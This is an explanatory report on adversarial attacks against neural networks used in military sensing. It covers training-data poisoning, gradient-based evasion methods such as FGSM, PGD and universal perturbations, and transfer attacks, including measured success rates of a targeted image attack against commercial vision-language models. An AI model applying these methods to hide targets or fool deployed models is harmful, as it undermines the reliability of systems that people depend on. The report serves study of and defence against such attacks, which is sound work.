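# Hidden data manipulation and neural network blind spots in military AI sensing

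## What a neural network does with sensor data, and where the data can be tampered with

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Armed forces use such programs to sort aerial video, satellite pictures, radar images, recordings of radio signals and other sensor data, mainly because there is too much for any staff of analysts to review. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis at the US Marine Corps staff college, describes Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017 to apply computer vision to military video. Some of the video systems involved produced more than 400 gigabytes of data per second.

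People can make a neural network err by changing its data, sometimes too slightly for an observer to notice. The study of such manipulation is called adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides the attacks by whether they happen during training, when the network learns from examples, or during deployment, when it handles new data.

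### From a sensor reading to scores and boxes

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values (red, green and blue) that usually run from 0 to 255. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for image networks, therefore consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Software often divides each number by 255 so that all of them lie between 0 and 1. Much of this subject depends on treating the picture as a single point in a space with 150,528 axes.

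An electro-optical (EO) sensor is a camera for visible or near-visible light, and its output already has this form. A thermal infrared sensor records the heat that objects give off, so it works in the dark, and typically yields one value per pixel. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines many echoes into one detailed image, by day or night and through cloud. A bright pixel in a SAR image means a strong echo, which depends on shape, material and angle, and hardly on colour. Signals sensing means receiving other people's radio emissions, such as the pulses of an air-defence radar. The receiver measures the incoming wave at very short intervals, and the sequence of measurements is the network's input.

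For every type of sensor, the network passes the list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result (many networks turn negative sums into zero). The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer gives one score per class, for example tank, truck, bus and empty ground, and a final formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If these are 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the software reports a tank with 92% confidence. Engineers call these numbers probabilities and write p(c | x) for the probability of class c given input x, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that answers with a score of 0.92 are right 92% of the time.

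That procedure gives one answer for a whole picture. Analysts more often want to know where things are, which object detectors can show. These networks produce many candidate boxes, each with a position, a size and its own class scores. Software then discards the boxes whose best score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also loses faint objects. Vassilev and colleagues note that hiding a vehicle from a detector is harder than hiding it from a plain classifier, because the attack has to succeed in several boxes of different scales at once.

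### Training, with two numbers instead of 150,528

Training sets a network's weights, which number in the millions for an ordinary image network. Training is easier to follow when each input is only two numbers. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses inputs of this kind to illustrate an attack. It has two classes of 25 training points each, one scattered around (−1.5, 0) on a plane and the other around (1.5, 0). In this report, the left class represents trucks and the right class represents tanks. The paper's classifier is a support vector machine, an older method that also learns a dividing line from examples, but the arithmetic below is for the smallest possible neural network, a single unit.

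The unit computes a score g = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it into a confidence p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) that the point is a tank. If the three adjustable numbers (w₁, w₂ and b) all start at 0, then g is 0 and p is 0.5 everywhere. The *loss* measures how wrong the answers are. A usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class, here −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Averaged over the centres of the two clouds, the slope for w₁ is −0.75 and the other two slopes are 0, so the training program raises w₁ and leaves the other two numbers unchanged. After one step of size 1, w₁ is 0.75, the confidence at the centre of the tank cloud is about 0.75, and the loss there drops to 0.28. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times, on batches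 of examples.

The *decision boundary* is the set of points where the answer changes. Here it is the vertical line x₁ = 0, with trucks to the left and tanks to the right. In an image network the boundary forms in the same way, but it is a folded surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

This toy model stays confident even far from its training examples, and the same property causes trouble in large networks. The point (40, 0) is far from every truck and tank in the training set, yet its score is 30 and the confidence is almost 1. A test on new points from the same two clouds would not reveal this problem, because none of them would land near (40, 0). A *blind spot* is a region that ordinary tests do not reach and where the network is confidently wrong.

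An attacker can also use the gradient to compute which change to the *input* moves the score fastest. The weights stay fixed in this calculation, whereas training adjusts the weights and keeps the data fixed.

### One image on its way to an operator

Suppose a drone's electro-optical (EO) camera films a road with a tank parked on it. The camera turns light into numbers, a radio link carries them to a ground station, software resizes the frame, and the network either draws a box around the tank or misses it. The operator sees the result. Before the network was deployed, people gathered training images, other people labelled them, and someone quite possibly started from a model that a different organisation had trained.

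The scene is the easiest place for the opponent to interfere, since the tank belongs to the opponent. Paint, netting and printed panels require no access to anyone's computer. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, observes that robotic systems appeal most for use in enemy-held areas, where the enemy also has the most control over the surroundings. This general kind of deception is old. *Big Bad Data*, a 2018 Breaking Defense report from a conference of US defence and intelligence officials, describes how Serbian forces in 1999 put pans of warm water in their decoys to make them look real to NATO's heat sensors as well as its cameras. A good decoy also misleads people, whereas a pattern aimed at a network's weaknesses can mislead the network while a person looking at the same frame still recognises a tank. Although the scene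 is easy to reach, the pattern has to work across changes of distance, angle and light, and through the limits of the camera.

An attacker could tamper with data at the sensor by pointing a laser into a camera's lens or installing malicious software in the camera. Radar has a vulnerability that cameras lack, because it works by receiving radio energy, which anyone with a suitable transmitter can send.

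Between sensor and network the data are a stream or a file. An intruder who could rewrite them there would have more freedom than at any other point, because each of the 150,528 values could be adjusted separately. Much laboratory work assumes this freedom, but in a well-run military system it is probably the hardest kind of access to get. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, recommends cryptographic hashes and digital signatures, which reveal alterations to data in storage or transit. Where armed forces apply them, an intruder needs the keys or access inside trusted software, and with either could do cruder damage, such as deleting the frame. A valid signature proves only that the data have not changed since signing, so it does not protect against a painted panel that was in front of the lens when the image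 was captured.

Outsiders can tamper with a training set in ways its owners may not expect. Large public image collections are often lists of web addresses, and a person who buys an expired domain on the list controls the picture at that address. According to NSA, an attacker can gain enough control to poison one such collection for as little as $60. Military image libraries seldom work this way, but they do grow, often with data from operations. *Big Bad Data* quotes the NSA's research director on a system in which analysts mark each finding thumbs-up or thumbs-down and the model improves from their marks. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) identifies poisoning as a threat to classifiers that are retrained on data gathered in use. For a military sensor, this means that the people under observation contribute to the next training set.

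NSA warns that inaccurate material harms the model trained on it and any later model built on that one. A force that never uses data collected from the public web may still inherit that data's faults through a pre-trained network from outside. The network's supplier may also have altered its weights or code directly, which would leave no bad training image to find.

### Pollution, poisoning and manipulation in use

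*Data pollution* is misleading content, whether deliberate or accidental, in the data that a model learns from or reads. *Data poisoning* is the deliberate pollution of training data to change what the model learns.

Many errors enter the data by accident, without any enemy action. Annotators mistake one vehicle for another. Labels become outdated when an army repaints its trucks or a depot becomes a school. Real pictures of rare weapons are scarce, so developers may fill the gap with synthetic images, and any errors in the generated shadows or radar echoes enter the training set as if they were fact. The NSA also lists duplicate records, missing descriptions of the data, and drift, which is the gradual departure of incoming data from the training data. One of its examples is a feed that switches from miles to kilometres.

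A wrong label looks the same in the file whether a tired annotator or a hostile one put it there, but an error chosen by an attacker can do more harm. In a test on handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues took a single image labeled as another digit, which could have been an honest mistake, and adjusted its pixels step by step to do the most damage. Adding one such image to a training set of 100 raised the error rate from between 2 and 5% to between 15 and 20%, well above the rate with the flipped label alone. The comparison between a chosen error and a random one is useful, but the figures do not carry over to a modern system, because the attacker knew all the training data and one image in 100 is a far larger share than one in a million.

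NSA's rule of thumb is that slow decline suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This seems right for an attacker who wants to wreck a model. It is much weaker against one who wants a single type of vehicle to go unnoticed, because that attacker has good reason to leave overall performance unchanged.

Manipulation at the time of use does not change the network. It usually involves an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered so that the model errs while a person would still judge it correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the standard definition in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The attacker adds a change δ, called the *perturbation*, to an image x. The attack succeeds if the top-scoring class for x + δ is no longer the correct one and the size of δ stays within a limit ε. For small test images, a common limit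 is ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The network works as before once the altered image is removed, whereas poisoning lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model. A *backdoor* combines both methods. The attacker plants a hidden rule through the training data and later activates it with a *trigger*, a pattern placed in the input.

### What an attacker wants and knows

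The attacker may want the network to miss an object that is there (a *false negative*) or to report one that is not (a *false positive*). The attacker may also want a particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve because there are many more ways to cause just any error. In Alhajjar's hypothetical examples, an autonomous weapon mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones, and a fighter jet is classified as a bird.

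In a *white-box* attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in a *black-box* attack the internals are hidden. Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that no attacker is completely ignorant, because an attacker knows at least what task the system performs and can guess from that what sort of data went into it. Brian Sadler of the US Army Research Laboratory told Breaking Defense, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system."

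Many black-box methods rely on sending the target model trial inputs and observing its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 trials. That is practical against a commercial service open to anyone, but an attacker cannot query an enemy's ground station. A military attacker without a captured or stolen copy of the model would more likely train a substitute and hope for *transfer*, the tendency of an adversarial example built on one model to fool another.

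### How researchers came upon the problem

In 2004 and 2005, two groups showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam message past the simple filters of the day and leave it readable. Biggio and Roli date the field from that work, and wrote partly to correct newcomers who thought it had begun with deep networks a decade later. Poisoning attacks followed in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the digit experiment came in 2012.

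In 2013 the same circle of researchers turned to evasion, which means manipulating the inputs to a classifier that has already been trained. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a later posting of that work, changed the pixels of a handwritten "3" until a classifier took it for a "7", although the altered image looked only faintly like a 7. They also disguised malicious PDF files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was usually enough to evade the simplest classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their scores were nearly flat in places and the gradient gave the attack no direction. When the researchers also made the files more closely resemble legitimate ones, the attack worked on neural networks too.

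Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found this weakness in deep image networks that year and coined the term "adversarial examples". They altered photographs that a network had classified correctly, making changes that were hardly visible even when the original and altered versions were side by side. The network labelled every altered picture shown in the paper an ostrich. Many of their altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training data, so the errors were hard to attribute to a quirk of one model. They concluded that such networks have "intrinsic blind spots".

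Biggio and colleagues had used the same phrase for regions where the classifier has little training data to go on, such as the point at (40, 0). The blind spots that Szegedy and colleagues found were right beside ordinary photographs, where researchers had assumed that a tiny change could not alter the answer. More than a decade of work has not removed these blind spots. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues judged neural networks far less robust than human vision.

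## How a tiny change to an input changes the answer

Szegedy and colleagues made their altered photographs by writing down what they wanted as a mathematical problem and having a computer search for a solution. Attackers have worked this way ever since, with better search methods.

### The attacker's problem

Written as a formula, with y for the correct class of image x and f(x) for the network's top-scoring class, the attacker needs a perturbation δ such that

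f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

Every value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, the valid range for pixel values. The limit ε applies to each value separately, so the attacker may alter all 150,528 of them at once.

Trying candidates one by one is impractical. Even at ε = 1/255, each value can rise by one brightness step, fall by one or stay the same, which allows up to 3^150,528 different pictures, a number with about 71,800 digits. The loss is a better guide to the search than the predicted class, because the loss changes gradually while the class stays the same until it suddenly changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines the attack as finding the permitted δ that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ stands for the network's weights. Once the loss is high enough, the network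 scores another class above the correct one.

An attack of this kind is *untargeted*, because any wrong answer will do. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t and requires f(x + δ) = t. A force that only wants its tank overlooked can use an untargeted attack, but it needs a targeted one to have the tank recorded as a bus. The original formulation by Szegedy and colleagues was targeted. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it, with no fixed limit on the change's size. They measured size as the overall length of the change instead of its largest single value.

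### The linear case, with numbers

The single unit from the truck-and-tank example shows why tiny changes can work, if it has many more inputs. Suppose it takes all 150,528 values of a photograph and computes g = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where a positive score means tank. Suppose also that every weight is +0.01 or −0.01.

Adding δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε. At ε = 1/255, each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004, but all 150,528 changes together lower it by about 5.9. A score of 3, which means 95% confidence in tank, becomes −2.9, which means 95% confidence in truck. No value in the picture has changed by more than one brightness step, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

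Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value goes up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root (about 388) of the number of inputs, so the score moves by about 0.015. The confidence stays within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. To match the attack, the noise would have to be 388 times as strong, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

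The weight of 0.01 is an illustration, and the ratio of √n between matched and random changes doesn't depend on it or on ε. If the weights differ in size, the ratio is somewhat lower, about 310 if they follow a bell curve. The ratio grows with the number of inputs. The two-number classifier had weights of 0.75 and 0 after its first training step, so a change of 1/255 could move its score by at most 0.003.

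Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by ε × m × n. They tested this on a single unit that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on normal digits to 99% on attacked ones. That took an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. The pictures were small and almost purely black and white, and people can still read them after such a change.

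Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes in their digit experiments. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where the whole brightness range is 1, made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A test with random noise can therefore suggest that a network is robust when it is not.

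Many deep networks are linear only in pieces. Within a small region of inputs, the score follows one linear rule, and beyond the region's edge it follows another. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version were in different regions, and that the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction did. The arithmetic above therefore explains how small changes can add up, but it does not describe exactly how a real network responds, and researchers still dispute whether linearity is the underlying cause.

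### Following the gradient

In a deep network the attacker cannot read the best direction off the weights, because the effect of each pixel depends on all the others. The gradient supplies the direction for one particular image. The *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow and colleagues uses it once:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss for the correct class. A backward pass through the layers then gives the slope of the loss for each of the 150,528 input values, a list written ∇ₓL. The attacker raises each value by ε if its slope is positive and lowers it by ε if its slope is negative, then clips the results to the permitted brightness range. The size of the slope doesn't affect the size of the change, because ε limits each value separately and there is no reason to use less than the full allowance. The whole attack takes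 about as much computation as one training step on one image.

In early tests of this method, Goodfellow and colleagues caused errors on 87% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, using ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 96.6%, so an operator who discarded low-confidence results would have kept most of these errors.

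The method's weakness is that it relies on the slope at the starting point for the whole distance. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, cites an error rate of 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, for every ε from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Making ε sixteen times larger changed the error rate by at most six percentage points, probably because the slope measured at the original image is a poor guide further away.

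*Projected gradient descent* deals with this by taking many small steps and measuring the slope afresh at each one. The attacker

1. starts at a random point within ε of the original image;
2. computes the gradient there and moves every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign;
3. moves any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit (this is the "projection");
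4. repeats the second and third steps a set number of times.

Take a pixel value of 100, with ε at 8 brightness steps and α at 2. The value may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the slope keeps pointing upwards, the value climbs to 108 and stays there, while a value whose slope changes sign on the way can turn back. (The name says "descent" because the method comes from minimisation problems; here it climbs the loss.)

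Mądry and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by training it on attacked images. With each pixel allowed to change by up to 8 brightness levels, the network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven small steps, and 45.8% under twenty. To check whether the result depended on luck, they started the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledge that this is not proof, because an isolated and much more damaging perturbation could exist where no search has looked. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes their multi-step method as the standard benchmark attack.

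To make either method targeted, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong class t instead of the correct class, and changes the input to lower that loss so that the model's confidence in t rises.

### How far accuracy falls without defences

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit. A better attack may lower it further, so it can only overstate a model's safety. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured it with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, one of which works without gradients. They trained ordinary networks with no protection as a baseline for their own defence and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

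| Test images and network | Unaltered | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes (ResNet18) | 91.67 | 39.15 | 6.46 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes (ResNet18) | 70.90 | 14.42 | 1.82 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Birds, 200 species (ResNet50) | 73.72 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Birds, 200 species (DenseNet121) | 76.88 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

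At 2/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below the 10% expected from random guessing. On the bird images, a change of one brightness step left about nine correct answers among 5,794 test images. A larger CIFAR-10 network did slightly better on unaltered images (93.55%) but slightly worse at 1/255 (37.51%), so accuracy on unaltered images did not reveal the weakness.

The bird networks are probably more vulnerable for two reasons. Their images have 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 for the CIFAR images, so an attacker can add up 49 times as many small changes, as in the linear example. Telling similar species apart is also harder and may depend on finer detail. The number of classes does not seem to explain much, since the network with 100 classes kept 14% of its answers at the same limit.

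These results assume the most favourable conditions for an attacker, who has the network's weights, can edit every pixel, and can prepare a separate perturbation for each image. The next experiments test attacks that don't use a separate perturbation for each image, and then attacks without access to the weights.

### One perturbation for many images

In the linear model, the best δ follows the signs of the weights, so the same pattern is best for pushing any image towards "truck". A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so it was not obvious that a single pattern could work there.

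Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single small pattern can change the labels a network gives to many different images. Their procedure starts with an empty pattern, v, and goes through a set of sample images. If adding v to an image doesn't already change its label, the procedure computes the smallest extra change that would carry the image across the decision boundary, adds this to v, and shrinks v back to the size limit. It makes several passes through the set, until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

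Each pattern was built from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with no pixel value changing by more than 10 brightness steps, and tested on 50,000 other photographs. On six networks, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the test photographs. Even a pattern built from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed over 30% of labels on one network. These figures count all changed labels, including some on photographs that the network had already misclassified.

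An attacker with a universal pattern does not need to see the picture in advance. A moving camera produces unpredictable frames, and calculating a separate change for each one would require time and access to the live feed. The attacker can instead add the same pattern to every frame, but still needs a way to get it into the data and a network to calculate it from.

The patterns also carried over between networks. The pattern built on the VGG-19 network changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five.

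### Transfer to models the attacker has never seen

An attacker who has no copy of the target model has to rely on transfer, which means using gradients from a substitute model to alter the image and then presenting that image to the target.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of adversarial examples that transfer from one model to another ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. In earlier digit-recognition experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, examples built on one small neural network caused an error rate of 6.6% on a slightly larger one, while examples built on the larger network caused an error rate of 20.3% on the smaller.

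In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran the first extensive test of whether attacks transfer between large networks. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, altered them to fool each network in turn, and tested the altered images on the other four. Those networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. The changes were large, averaging about 23 brightness steps (root mean square). Changes averaging below 2 steps fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. An attacker without the target model therefore needs a bigger and potentially more visible change.

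Targeted attacks were much harder to transfer, because the other networks were often wrong but almost never gave the label the attacker wanted. Liu and colleagues addressed this by designing each perturbation to fool several substitute networks at once. A perturbation that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one, and a large proportion of their targeted examples then transferred with the chosen label. Some also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know.

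The gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other, which complicates the simple linear account. The steepest direction on one network was no guide to the steepest direction on another, but their decision boundaries lay in similar places. A perturbation can apparently cross a boundary that two networks share without following the steepest path on both.

In 2022 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation that advises the military, tested how much an attacker's knowledge of a network affects the attack. The tests, reported in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, used the one-step method against a small network with 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attacker with the exact weights cut accuracy to 8%. One who had the training data and knew the network's design, but had to train a substitute,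 cut it to 10%. Accuracy fell to 15% when the attacker knew only the design, 16% when the attacker had only the data, and 18% when the attacker had neither. It fell to 20% when the researchers also blurred the least informed attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor.

Secrecy about the model therefore gained the defender 10 to 12 percentage points, but the system was still useless under attack. It is doubtful how far this result applies to a military system. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that any substitute trained on similar pictures ends up close to the target. An opponent who has to guess what a classified collection of radar images looks like would have a harder task. The network was also far smaller and less accurate than those in use even then, and the attacker could edit every pixel, which the researchers considered unlikely against a real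 sensor.

### Attacks on current commercial models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are much larger than the networks in these early tests, and the companies that sell them keep their weights secret. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked six of them using only transfer. They posted the paper in February 2026 and have since revised it to cover newer models.

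M-Attack-V2 is a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses a source picture to alter and a target picture whose content the model should report instead. The substitute models are four openly available versions of CLIP, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. Over 300 small steps, the program adjusts the source picture so that its list of numbers more closely resembles the target's. At each step it compares cropped pieces instead of the whole picture. An earlier version used one random crop per step, and the gradients from successive crops had almost nothing in common, even when the crops overlapped heavily. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients over ten crops, which cancels much of this variation, and also compares the source with two further pictures similar to the target.

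An attack counted as successful if another AI model rated the answer close enough in meaning to the target picture. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against models from OpenAI (the three GPT-6 models), Anthropic (Claude), xAI (Grok) and Google (Gemini).

| Model | ε = 16/255, 100 picture pairs | ε = 16/255, 1,000 picture pairs | ε = 8/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
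| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 53 | 44 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 52 | 51 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76 | 61 | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 88 | 69 | 20 |

The figures for 1,000 pairs are more reliable than those for 100 pairs, which vary a good deal between runs. A separate 100-pair run at ε = 16/255 gave 58% instead of 76% for GPT-6 Luna, and 68% instead of 60% for GPT-6 Astra. The measure of success is also fairly lenient. When Zhao and colleagues counted only answers that contained every keyword assigned to the target picture, the rate was 20% on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. An answer that matched neither picture counted as a failure, so a failed attack does not mean the model described the original picture correctly. Adding two more substitute models of different types raised the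 rate to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

An ε of 16/255 is twice the usual limit for small test images, but human viewers in a study still took most of the altered pictures to be unaltered. At 4/255 the attack mostly fails, except on Grok 4.7. The undefended bird classifiers gave almost no correct answers at 1/255, but in that case the attacker had access to their weights and any wrong answer counted as a success.

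OpenAI's newer models seem to resist the attack better than its older ones. The same method succeeded in 96 to 100% of attempts on GPT-5, but the comparison is rough because a different AI model judged those answers. The researchers do not explain the improvement. It may not last, since the changes to the method raised the attack's success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 40% to 60%.

In one additional test, closer to military use, they altered aerial and satellite images from PatternNet, a public collection. They succeeded in 93% of attempts on GPT-4o, 97% on Gemini 2.5 and 73% on Claude 3.7. All three are older models, and the attacker again edited the image file directly.

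## Why networks respond to patterns that people ignore

An attacker can compute an adversarial example without knowing why it works. Salvatore and colleagues reviewed the theories of why these examples work in March 2026 and found no consensus. The cause matters to defenders because a weakness that comes from the training data needs a different remedy from one that comes from the network's design.

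### Too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that attacks work because networks behave almost linearly around any given image, so many small changes add up, as in the truck-and-tank arithmetic. Engineers build networks this way on purpose, because near-linear units are easier to train. The first guesses had instead blamed extreme nonlinearity. They held that the decision boundary was so crumpled that wrong answers sat in tiny pockets among the right ones, and an attack worked by hitting a pocket.

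Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along the attack direction and recorded the network's ten scores. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. If attacks depended on pockets, the errors should have stopped once the image had passed through one. Networks that all resemble one linear classifier should also often make the same mistake, which pockets would not explain. To test this, the researchers attacked a deep network and showed the altered digits to a one-layer linear classifier. When both were wrong, their answers matched 84.6% of the time.

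Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network. But such networks generalise badly, and the researchers could not get deeper versions to both resist attack and learn the training set well.

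Linearity does not easily explain why multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones, and making networks less linear has not made them more robust. The theory also does not explain why training produces weights that respond to these particular patterns.

The number of inputs does seem to matter, as it should if the linear argument is right. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared attacks on the same kinds of image at different resolutions. On one collection, the mean squared change in an untargeted attack fell by a factor of about 15 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. Some theorists had proved that, for certain idealised data, most inputs lie close to the decision boundary of any classifier, which would make robustness impossible. Real images do not meet the assumptions of those proofs, because each class occupies a small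 part of the space of possible images, but the attacks still became easier as resolution rose. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or something specific to neural networks.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help to tell the classes apart, and that a network learns them because nothing in its training favours the patterns people use.

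Take two classes, with y = +1 for a tank and y = −1 for a truck. A *feature* is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it averages 0 over the data with a variance of 1. With E for the average over all images, a feature is

- useful if E[y × f(x)] is above zero;
- robustly useful if E[the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) for any permitted δ] is also above zero.

A *non-robust feature* helps identify the correct class on ordinary images but not under attack. Suppose a faint texture scores 0.5 on average in favour of the correct class, and the largest permitted perturbation can lower that score by 2. Under attack its average falls to −1.5, which points to the wrong class. The outline of a gun barrel might score 0.8 and drop by only 0.1, so an attacker could do little with it. Standard training teaches the network to use both kinds of feature.

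To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, then altered each training image until that network assigned it to the next class in the list, and changed the label to match. The changes averaged about two brightness steps per value. For example, a picture of a ship still looked like a ship, but it now had a faint pattern that the network classified as a truck, and it was labelled "truck". They then trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

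A network that had learned from the visible content would label every normal ship a truck and get everything wrong. The new network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, accuracy was 63.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the two figures were 64.4% and 87.9%. Networks trained normally scored 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on the ImageNet version. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about trucks, enough for a network to recognise a normal truck without training on any correctly labelled ones.

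The reverse experiment gave a less clear result. Ilyas and colleagues took a network that they had hardened by training it on attacked images, and built a new training set that contained, as far as possible, only the features this network used. For each original image, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until the hardened network's last internal layer gave nearly the same output for both. They then trained another network on this set without hardening it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on normal CIFAR-10 test images. The limit applies to the overall length of the change, and a length of 0.5 equals about two brightness steps per value, as in the mislabelling experiment.

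| Training | Unaltered | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary training, filtered images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Training on attacked images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

Changing only the data made an ordinary network far more robust, but it closed less than a third of the gap at the larger limit. The filter was imperfect, so this result does not refute the theory, but other causes remain possible.

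Other researchers tested these claims in the online journal *Distill*. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether the altered images also contained weak traces of features that people can see. They did in the version with random labels, where a simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images. In the version with shifted labels, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% accuracy from the shifted-label version is therefore better evidence than the higher figure from the random-label version.

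*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples that seem to be quirks of a single network. The attack searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the right answer. These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas perturbations from the usual method fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the perturbed images with shifted labels got 2.5% of normal images right, so the perturbations carried nothing about the new class that another network could learn.

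Nakkiran also showed that wrong labels can create the weakness. He trained a network to tell nearly white squares from nearly black ones, with one label in ten wrong. An almost perfectly robust rule exists for this task, and the network learned it early in training. As training continued, the network's decision boundary bent to fit the wrong labels. By the end, a change of 0.01 reversed nearly every answer, although the robust rule tolerates a change of 0.9. The task is artificial, but mislabelled vehicles are common enough in real collections to make this mechanism a concern.

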